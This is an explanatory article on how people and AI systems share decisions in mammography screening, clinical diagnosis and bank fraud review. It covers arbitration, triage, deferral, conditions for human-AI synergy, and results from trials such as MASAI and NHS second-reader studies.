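# Shared decisions between people and AI in healthcare, finance and logistics

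## What it means for a person and an AI to decide together

Hospitals, lenders and warehouses have long used software that advises their staff. In some of them, an AI system now makes part of the decision. It may vote on a case, sort cases so that people examine some more closely, or act unless a person stops it. Breast cancer screening is one of the clearest examples.

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every second year, and two radiologists have traditionally read each one. In June 2023 Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm replaced one of the two with an AI system, as Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist*. The hospital had first tested the idea on 55,581 women. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how decisions were made in that trial.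 The AI gives each examination a score for how abnormal it looks, and a score of 53.4 or more counts as an abnormal read. The radiologists first read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If every read is normal, the hospital tells the woman so. If any read is abnormal, including the AI's, two radiologists discuss the scan together, with the AI's score and markings in view, and decide whether to recall her for more tests.

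When the one remaining radiologist calls a scan normal, the AI's score determines whether anyone looks again. Two radiologists do if the score is 60, but nobody does if it is 40, even though no radiologist chose to follow the AI. Karin Dembrower, the department's head physician, says that the radiologist is "the lead and the decision maker". That is true of recalls, since the AI cannot recall anyone by itself. It is less obviously true of scans that one radiologist and the AI both pass, because the AI's read replaces a second radiologist's.

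In a shared decision, or co-decision, an AI system partly determines the outcome through its own vote, sorting or action. Advice falls short of this because the person is free to ignore it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they began to use an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists could override the AI by replacing its output with their own. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. We can't tell from these figures alone whether they had learned when to trust the AI or had simply stopped questioning its output. Either way, when people accept 88% of an AI's positive findings, its advice is getting close to a vote. The same problem arises in law. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, cite a ruling by the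 EU's Court of Justice that merely producing a credit score can amount to an automated decision.

### From advice to action

Arrangements between people and AI systems differ in how much they leave to the AI. Advice leaves it the least, but the order in which the person and the AI answer still matters. In a trial with 70 doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, showed some doctors the AI's diagnosis before they had formed their own, and others only after they had written theirs down. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it. When the doctors went first, the AI saw their answers before giving its own and tended to repeat them, which made its second opinion less independent than it looked. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) gives a finance example of the same arrangement, in which an investor weighs an AI's recommendation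 against their own view of the market.

The AI has more say when it gets an equal vote. The person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, another reader or a panel settles the case through arbitration. The Stockholm hospital's procedure is a version of this. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler version, using answers that people and AI systems had already given in ten datasets ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. If one person and the AI agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed that second person, depending on the dataset, so arbitration can add a lot of work. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) found that some screening designs avoid this work by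 recalling every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist marks as abnormal. That rule gives the radiologist less control, because the AI can recall a woman against the radiologist's judgement.

In triage, the AI sorts cases by risk, and people then give some cases more attention than others. In the Swedish screening trial MASAI, for example, software rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans rated 10 and one read all the others, so only the highest-rated scans had a second reader who might catch a cancer that the first missed. The rating also influenced which women were recalled. Sossavi and colleagues note that the radiologists recalled women in the riskiest 1% unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

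Deferral goes a step further and gives each case either to the AI or to a person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) stress in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that only one of the two then produces the final judgement, so there is nothing to combine. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed a simulation that applied such a rule to 82,851 German screening examinations. The AI cleared the scans it rated confidently normal, recalled the women whose scans it rated confidently abnormal, and left the rest to a single radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues classify this as triage too, but it seems worth keeping a separate word for scans that no radiologist reads, because that is very different from having one radiologist read a scan instead of two. The motive for deferral is often cost as much as accuracy. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, mentions limits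 on how often a system may call on its human expert.

Some systems go beyond deferral and act by default, leaving the person a veto. Baum and Laux illustrate this with an old scale of automation levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level six, it gives the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. Although the levels are adjacent, Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind, because the process no longer depends on the person to continue. For example, if warehouse software draws up the nightly order for new stock and the planner is off sick, an order that needs the planner's approval won't go out, but one that the planner can only veto will.

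The AI decides most when it acts under rules that a person has set in advance and nobody checks individual cases. A lender might let software grant loans up to a fixed sum to applicants above a fixed income, and have a manager review those limits every month. The monthly review matters because, for Baum and Laux, setting limits counts as control over a running system only if the person can look at how the system behaves and revise the limits; otherwise it is just design. The manager assesses whether the limits let through the right kind of loan, rather than whether a particular loan was sound, as a loan officer would.

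*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that participants often wanted an AI to carry out large parts of a task alone, within bounds, while they kept the consequential decisions for themselves. Pure rule-setting seems to satisfy only the first of these wishes, because nobody reviews individual loans, even the consequential ones.

The order is approximate because working systems combine these arrangements. MASAI combined triage with advice by also showing radiologists the AI's marks on scans rated 8 or higher. In Stockholm, the AI votes first and then acts as an adviser when the two radiologists consider its score in their discussion.

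### Person alone, AI alone, both together

Whether any of this is a good idea depends on three scores, taken on the same kind of case: how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, draw two comparisons from them. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Many researchers call the latter complementarity, and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on errors:

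L(together) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }

Here L is the error each makes on cases whose true answers the researchers know. The minimum on the right is the error of whichever of the two is better alone.

A study that never measures the AI alone cannot show synergy, however large the gain it finds, because synergy means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People got 55% right alone and 69% with an AI's help, but the AI alone got 73%, so putting a person in charge of it lowered accuracy by four points. The same experimenters used the same design, with an equally accurate AI, for identifying birds in pictures. People alone got 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy. Without the AI-alone scores, the hotel reviews would look like the better case for teamwork,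 with a gain of 14 points against nine for the birds.

Most studies do leave that score out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measured effects of pairing people with generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. (On average the pairs showed augmentation and fell short of synergy.)

The omission can be reasonable. Where law, ethics or safety rules out an AI acting alone, the practical question is whether it helps the person, which is what augmentation measures. But this reason is getting weaker in medicine. According to the medical information service epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors, or than hybrids that doctors control, at five basic cognitive tasks of medicine. Even someone who disagrees with them could think that AI alone belongs in the comparison,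 because it has serious advocates.

Synergy is also only a relative standard, so a hospital's diagnostic service could have it and still be bad. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two poor deciders can achieve synergy by being less bad together than apart, and that the definition ignores the time and effort the improvement took.

### One hundred cases

A made-up example shows where synergy has to come from. A person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

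| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 |

The person scores 80 and the AI 85. Suppose that the pair keeps any answer on which the two agree. Then it has 70 cases right and 5 wrong before anyone has weighed anything up, and everything depends on the other 25. These are the disagreement cases, on which the person's own answer and the AI's answer differ. Someone who always picked the right side would score 95, and no way of choosing between the two answers can do better. (In tasks with more than two possible answers, a discussion might turn up a third answer that neither had thought of.)

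Always siding with the AI settles 15 of the 25 correctly and gives a total of 85, the AI's own score. So the pair beats the AI only if it settles more than 15 correctly, or over 60%. Tossing a coin settles 12.5 correctly on average, for a total of 82.5. That is two and a half points better than the unaided person, which is rather awkward for studies that report only augmentation, because tossing a coin takes no skill at telling good advice from bad.

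In the 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well. Meehl also described the standard exception. A formula may predict quite reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that the model does not take into account.

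Campagner and colleagues describe such cases as relatively uncommon, and their mathematics represents the idea as a chance above zero that the person is right where the algorithm is wrong. In the example, these cases would be among the ten that only the person gets right. They may not make up all ten, because a person can also be right by reading the same picture better or by luck, and a lucky override doesn't help in choosing the next case to override.

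When a person and an AI disagree, the person can make two kinds of error. Automation bias is following the AI when it is wrong and the person's own first judgement was right, and it loses points among the ten cases. Doctors in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) occasionally dropped a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one. Researchers can count such errors case by case only if they record the person's answer before showing the AI's. The other error, under-weighting, is giving the AI's output less influence than its accuracy warrants, and it loses points among the fifteen. Researchers can detect it only over many cases, because a person may have had a good reason to reject the AI's answer in any single case.

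Berger and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Automation bias therefore occurred in a fifth of the cases that allowed it, but giving the AI's answers too little weight did more damage. At those rates, the person in the example would correctly settle about 5 of the 15 cases where only the AI was right and 8 of the 10 where only the person was right. The total would be roughly 83 correct answers, slightly more than if a coin flip settled each disagreement but fewer than the AI would get alone.

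The tie-breakers, who had not seen the AI's answer, sided with it 71% of the time when it was right and went against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, they would get about 85.4 of the 100 cases right, slightly more than the AI. The rates are averages over ten datasets and will not apply as neatly to any real clinic. Still, the tie-breakers let through far more of the AI's mistakes than the advised people did and got more cases right overall, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

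## When two deciders can beat the better one

In the 100-case example, the person and the AI together could beat the AI alone only if they settled enough of their disagreements correctly. Campagner and colleagues generalized this condition and checked it against seven clinical datasets.

They label each case with three digits. These record in turn whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). A disagreement can end in four ways:

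| Pattern | Person | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | right | wrong | right | The person rightly overrode the AI |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | The person wrongly overrode the AI |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | The person rightly switched to the AI's answer |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | The person wrongly switched (automation bias) |

Two conditions compare these patterns, where Pr stands for a pattern's share of all cases:

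Human Correction: Pr(101) > Pr(010)

Algorithmic Correction: Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Human Correction holds if more than half of the person's overrides are right. Algorithmic Correction holds if more than half of the switches to the AI's answer are right.

Suppose the final decision always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on. By Theorem 1, synergy then occurs exactly when both conditions hold. The proof counts cases. The final decision is right and the AI wrong in every 101 case, and the reverse is true in every 010 case. In all other cases, both are right or both are wrong, so the final decision beats the AI if the 101 cases outnumber the 010 cases. Likewise, it beats the person if the 011 cases outnumber the 100 cases.

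Real people sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. That costs a point if the shared answer was right (110) and gains one if it was wrong (001). Theorem 4 allows for this. Let N be the net loss from such second thoughts, which is the share of 110 cases minus the share of 001 cases. Synergy then occurs exactly when the margins on both kinds of disagreement are larger than N:

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > N

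Pr(011) − Pr(100) > N

The theorem only rearranges the definition of synergy, so it holds for any data. It is useful for finding the cases where a team loses points.

If the AI is more accurate than the person, and second thoughts do no net harm, only Human Correction is in doubt, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. A hospital whose AI outperforms its doctors therefore only needs to check whether the doctors are right in more than half of their overrides. Likewise, if the doctors are more accurate, only Algorithmic Correction is in doubt.

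Whether a team shows synergy depends on the benchmark. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares the team with whichever of the two deciders did better on each case. In the 100-case example, that benchmark is 95. A team that only chooses between the two answers can match it but never beat it, so by this measure it could never show synergy.

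### Seven clinical datasets

In all seven studies, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real one. The published counts are as follows:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
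| 101 (rightly overrode) | 202 | 954 |
| 010 (wrongly overrode) | 238 | 251 |
| 011 (rightly switched) | 46 | 827 |
| 100 (wrongly switched) | 21 | 540 |
| 001 (dropped a wrong shared answer) | 1 | 245 |
| 110 (dropped a right shared answer) | 11 | 173 |
| 111 (all right) | 947 | 6,464 |
| 000 (all wrong) | 82 | 1,126 |
| Person's accuracy | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| AI's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Final accuracy | 0.77 | 0.80 |

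The radiologists overrode the AI 440 times and were right 202 times (46%), so Human Correction fails. Their final decisions included 15 more correct answers than their first ones, which is augmentation, but 46 fewer than the AI's, so there was no synergy.

The endoscopists easily passed the test of Human Correction, by 954 to 251. Because they were more accurate than their AI, they were more at risk of failing Algorithmic Correction, but they passed that by 827 to 540. The AI led them to correct 827 wrong answers and give up 540 right ones. Their second thoughts also helped a little, and they finished 3.4 points above their own unaided accuracy. They did this despite a good deal of automation bias, giving up their answer 36% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

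Three of the seven datasets showed synergy: colorectal endoscopy, spinal X-rays, and an endoscopy task in which doctors rated the activity of ulcerative colitis. The X-ray study had the largest gain, about nine points, even though its orthopaedists abandoned 16 right answers they shared with the AI and only 10 wrong ones. Their margins on disagreements, 36 and 33 cases, were both larger than this net loss of 6, as Theorem 4 requires for synergy.

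The AI was more accurate than the doctors in the four studies without synergy, and one to four points less accurate in the other three. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI weakens people's habit of correcting it.

The pattern is there, but the counts suggest that it arose because doctors gave the AI's answers too little weight, not because they stopped correcting its mistakes. In the four failures, doctors who had been right where the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. When only the AI was right, they adopted its answer in just 16% to 41% of cases. This under-weighting does more harm as the AI improves, because there are then more cases in which only the AI is right. In a study of bleeding risk, for example, only the AI was right in 1,025 cases and only the doctor in 485. Given how many of their right answers they kept, the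 doctors needed to keep fewer than 40% of their wrong answers in those 1,025 cases to beat the AI, but they kept 63%.

Seven datasets are too few to establish how the AI's strength affects synergy, especially without a controlled comparison. Both studies with a real AI showed synergy, and four of the five with a simulated AI did not, so the AI's strength may matter less than these results suggest.

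### Mistakes in common

People can correct an AI only where their mistakes differ from its own. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure the overlap by the error correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one party's mistakes are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same cases. When both have the same error rate e, the share of cases that both get wrong is

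e² + ρ·e(1 − e)

Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 4% of cases and they disagree on 32%. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on 12% and they disagree on 16%. Someone who always picked the right side when they disagreed would score 96% in the first case and 88% in the second. The person and the AI are individually as accurate in both cases, but in the second they can correct far fewer of each other's errors.

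To benefit from low overlap, the pair needs some sign of which answer to trust, and the obvious one is confidence. Confidence works if each party tends to be surer when right than when wrong, an ability psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied both ingredients with 1,200 photographs of everyday things such as chairs, boats and bears, distorted to four degrees. They had 145 people sort the pictures into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks did the same task, and no person saw a network's answer. A statistical model learned from pictures with known labels how reliable each party's confidence was, then calculated which label best explained both answers to a new picture.

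The estimated correlation between underlying confidence scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, against about 0.7 for two people or two networks. These scores are not errors, but their correlation reflects the same overlap. For two equally good judges, the study's formula multiplies the strength of one judge's evidence by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. A second judge therefore adds 8% at a correlation of 0.7 and 20% at 0.4, so a second opinion of a different kind can help more than another of the same kind.

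Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person paired with a network beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This is a harder test than synergy, since two people already beat one. Mixed pairs passed it only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs got 64% right when the statistical model used only their answers, and 71% when it also used the network's confidence. Adding people's confidence ratings and a correction for each party's typical mistakes raised this to 75%.

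Guo and colleagues go further, claiming that once ρ reaches a certain threshold, no rule based on the two answers and confidence levels can beat the better judge. The threshold's exact value is doubtful. Their formula for it applies to judges who are barely better than chance, yet they also state that two judges with 80% accuracy need a correlation below 0.8. Entering 80% in the formula gives 3.2, which is higher than any correlation can be. The existence of a threshold is also hard to reconcile with the model of Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally good judges gain something from each other at any correlation below 1.

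Their data do support the general direction. They analysed 4,000 pairings of a person and a network on the distorted photographs. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average over their better member, while the rest gained 0.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger where the person and the network differed more in metacognitive sensitivity, although the measure of sensitivity also rises with accuracy.

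Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that a person can improve the decisions of a more accurate AI. They asked neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 to tell real research abstracts from copies with altered results. The models were slightly better at this than the experts, yet adding a human to any team of models improved it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers ignored confidence and used only the answers. They deliberately avoided the best available models, because a vastly superior partner may leave a person nothing to add. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result may not carry over to today's much stronger models.

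### No free lunch

These statistical methods used a record of how both parties had done on cases with known answers. A doctor looking at an AI's confidence score usually has no such record. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no one can guarantee much without one.

Their assumptions are fairly favorable to the team. Every case has a yes-or-no answer, and all errors count equally. Each decider gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, so 90% of the cases it rates at 90% really are yes. A fixed, non-random rule turns the two probabilities into a final answer, using no other information. The rule counts as reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate decider in any situation that fits these assumptions. This is a weak requirement, but the only rules that meet it in effect always follow the same decider.

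In a made-up example of what goes wrong, a bank's fraud reviewer and its AI each estimate the chance that an alert is real fraud.

| Alerts | Reviewer's estimate | AI's estimate | Actual frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 90% | 72 |
| 8 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2 |

The reviewer and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Each gives a 90% chance of fraud to 80 alerts, of which 72 are frauds, and a 20% chance to ten alerts, of which two are. Alone, each gets 80 of the 90 right. If the bank follows whichever is more confident, or averages their estimates, it labels all 16 alerts on which they disagree as fraud. None of them are, so the score falls to 72. The reviewer's 90% was accurate across all 80 alerts that received it, but none of the eight on which the AI disagreed were frauds.

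A bank that had studied these alerts would know that disagreement means no fraud, and could get 88 of them right by following that rule. The same rule might fail badly at another bank.

Synergy is possible, but calibration alone can't guarantee it. The theorem applies even to rules that use each decider's probability on every case. This makes it much stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they describe it as being about rules based only on each party's overall accuracy.

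Peng and colleagues identify three ways that two deciders can beat the better one. If the deciders' judgements are independent, a majority vote can beat any one of them, but nobody can ensure that a person and an AI are independent. A rule for combining their judgements can also be learned from records of how both parties did on the same cases. Finally, one party can make the decisions while the other steps in only when certain. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg case, and it is safe only if the certainty is complete and justified. Being 95% sure isn't enough, for the same reason that 90% wasn't enough in the example.

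### Learning when to defer

Deferral puts such records to use. Under an older method, rejection learning, a model passes on any case about which it is too unsure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who receives the case. Suppose a model is bad at spotting melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would send those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them than the model. They proposed learning to defer, which trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system:

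total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Here, s is 1 if the model passes the case to the person and 0 if it answers. Rejection learning is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same every time.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when all errors count equally. It is to defer whenever

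probability that the model's best answer is right ≤ probability that the person is right

with both probabilities based on what the model can see of the case. If the model is 70% sure of its answer and the person gets 80% of such cases right, the person should decide.

Training a model to follow this rule is hard because the number of errors changes in jumps. A small adjustment to the model usually leaves the number unchanged, so it rarely shows which adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth measure and treat "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside ordinary ones such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". For each training case, the measure rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer, and also to "defer" if the person got that case right. They prove that a model that minimises this measure follows the best rule.

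That proof places no limits on the kind of model, but real models are limited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that early extensions of the method to several experts lack a further guarantee for limited models, so training might not find an error-free model of the chosen type even if one exists.

Training a model to answer and to defer at the same time also involves a trade-off. It lets a simple model concentrate on the cases that people find hard and neglect the rest. But Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that the model will then perform worst on the cases it has to take over when people are unavailable. They train the part that answers and the part that defers separately.

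Broken-leg cases are difficult for any deferral rule because the rule uses the model's data to choose who decides. If those data contain no sign of the broken leg, the rule may assign the case to the model, and the person who knows about the leg never sees it.

### When reviewers are few

Mozannar and Sontag's rule treats each case separately, which assumes that people have time for every case they would handle better. Bank staff don't have that much time. If one fraud analyst were better than the AI and all the other analysts on every alert, the rule would send that analyst every alert.

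When analysts can't review every alert, the bank needs to know where a review prevents the most harm. Suppose an analyst has time to check only one of two alerts. On the first, the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the analyst 90%. On the second, the AI has an 85% chance and the analyst 95%. The analyst is better at both but should check the first, where a review raises the chance of a correct decision by 30 percentage points instead of 10. The choice also depends on how much harm an error would do, which differs between missing a fraud and turning away an honest customer.

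*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai built to study this problem. The dataset starts from a million artificial applications for bank accounts, generated from real, anonymised ones, and adds the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. A formula sets each analyst's chance of misjudging an application, based on the application's details and a fraud score from an AI. Some analysts rely heavily on that score, and others are more likely to reject older customers unfairly. Each analyst can handle a limited number of cases in a batch, and in some tests half of the analysts are absent.

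The AI alone produced an error cost of 918. Sending some of its doubtful cases to randomly chosen analysts cut this to between 746 and 768, depending on the scenario. Alves and colleagues then tried to predict which analyst would do best on each case. When all kinds of analysts were available, this did worse than random assignment in every scenario, with error costs between 765 and 790. They suspect the training data held too few frauds to give good estimates. Prediction did help in some tests with only one kind of analyst, such as those who relied on a few details of an application.

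The 2024 study had more success. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided them among nine simulated analysts and an AI classifier. Only one analyst had reviewed each past alert the system learned from, which is much closer to the data a bank would have than a file in which every analyst reviewed every alert. It used these alerts to estimate how likely each analyst was to be right on each new one. A solver then found the best way to divide the whole batch within everyone's limit. Because only this last step used the limits, the bank could change them daily without retraining anything.

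In one typical scenario, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a false alarm. If each missed fraud counts as 1, the classifier alone cost 4.58 per 100 alerts, random assignment cost 4.0 and the new system cost 3.4. Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4% over six scenarios. In one of the six, the system did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of who would be right were particularly poor, ranking worse than chance.

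Neither fraud study can show synergy, because neither measures the analysts working without the AI. More importantly, the analysts are simulated and the researchers chose how good they were, so the benefit of involving them partly reflects that choice. The FiFAR paper says that a bank would need data from its real staff before using such a system. Simulated experts are common in research on deferral, since few public datasets record several people's judgements on the same cases.

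The way the system assigns alerts could also affect how real analysts are judged. Alves and colleagues warn that it may send the hardest alerts to the best analyst, whose error rate would then rise and whose performance review might suffer. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow a fair comparison between them and help the system detect changes in anyone's judgement.

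## Breast screening: AI as a reader and as a sorter of scans

Both fraud studies had to simulate their analysts, but breast screening has real readers and patients, and follow-up records show years later which women had cancer. That makes it one of the best places to study what happens when people share decisions with an AI.

### Two readers and a panel

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine each mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers 115,973 NHS screenings, of which 0.8% led to a cancer diagnosis at the time. Readers see more than a hundred normal scans for every cancer, so a cancer is easy to miss, and the second reader is there to catch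 what the first one misses.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two London centres with different arbitration rules. One sends a scan to arbitration only if the readers disagree, while the other also sends scans that both readers want to recall.

Arbitration exists mainly to spare healthy women needless recalls. If every abnormal read at the two centres had led to a recall, 8.7% of the women without cancer would have come back for tests. Panels that judged the same scans for the study cut this to 3.5%, but they also dismissed 7.4% of the cancers that the original screening had found. No AI was involved in those decisions.

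Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a screening service recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. Both depend on how long researchers wait to see who had cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers were visible on the scan and others grew later, so even perfect readers would not eliminate them.

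### MASAI: the AI sorts the scans

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, the Swedish trial that combined triage with AI marks on the higher-scoring scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

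| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The last row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper that also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading.

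MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether screening with AI was acceptably close to standard screening or better. The researchers set a margin of 20%, so they had to rule out a larger rise in the rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so screening with AI passed.

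The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although news reports often led with a 12% fall. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and the p-value is 0.41. About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with about 93 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). These figures are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only as descriptive results.

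The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, these were 6.4 and 1.55 per 1,000 women, giving a sensitivity of 80.5%. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed in the two years before the next screening.

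The AI may have helped radiologists find these extra cancers one or more screening rounds earlier, which could save lives. Or some of the cancers may never have gone on to cause harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. The position paper favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but slow-growing cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast. The next screening round would be a better test. If the AI only brought diagnoses forward, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round than women in the other group.

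MASAI can't show synergy because it had no AI-only group. It also doesn't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking them. It does show that a screening service can find more cancers with much less reading and no more false alarms, which is the most useful finding for a service short of radiologists.

The Stockholm trial gives some idea of what the missing group might have looked like. Sossavi and colleagues list its results for three ways of reading the same 55,581 women's scans:

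| | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |

The AI and a radiologist together found about 15 more cancers than the AI alone, with nearly 700 more recalls, or roughly 46 for each extra cancer. Whether that counts as synergy depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, because the definition of synergy assumes a single measure of error, which someone has to choose in screening. The AI's own cancer total is also uncertain, because a cancer that only the AI flagged was not counted if the radiologists dismissed it in their discussion.

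### The NHS and Google: the AI replaces the second reader

In the two NHS studies, Google's AI replaced the second reader, and Google researchers took part in both studies. Kelly and colleagues first compared the AI alone with the first human reader on past scans. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the reader. Both figures look low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. The AI's specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The AI flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer.

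Kelly and colleagues then calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. But they left out arbitration, so in effect they counted a cancer as found if either reader flagged it.

Warren and colleagues returned the last step, arbitration, to people. They took the records of 50,000 women from two of the same centres and could analyse 45,602. For each woman, one version of the decision combined the two original readers' opinions, and another combined the first reader's opinion with the AI's. Under each centre's usual rule, a total of 8,732 cases needed arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 readers settled these cases at their normal workstations. They saw the scan, any scan from the previous round, the earlier reader's notes and, in the AI version, boxes that the software had drawn around suspicious areas. The scans were years old, so the outcome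 did not affect any patient's care.

The table shows how many women each version would have recalled before arbitration, if one abnormal read were enough, and after it.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
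| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the version with the AI caught more than twice as many of the cancers that screening had originally missed. After arbitration, most of that advantage was gone. The final detection rates were 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. The AI version was no worse than two human readers in sensitivity or specificity, within the study's margin of five percentage points. But most of the earlier diagnoses that Kelly and colleagues had calculated did not occur when people made the final decisions.

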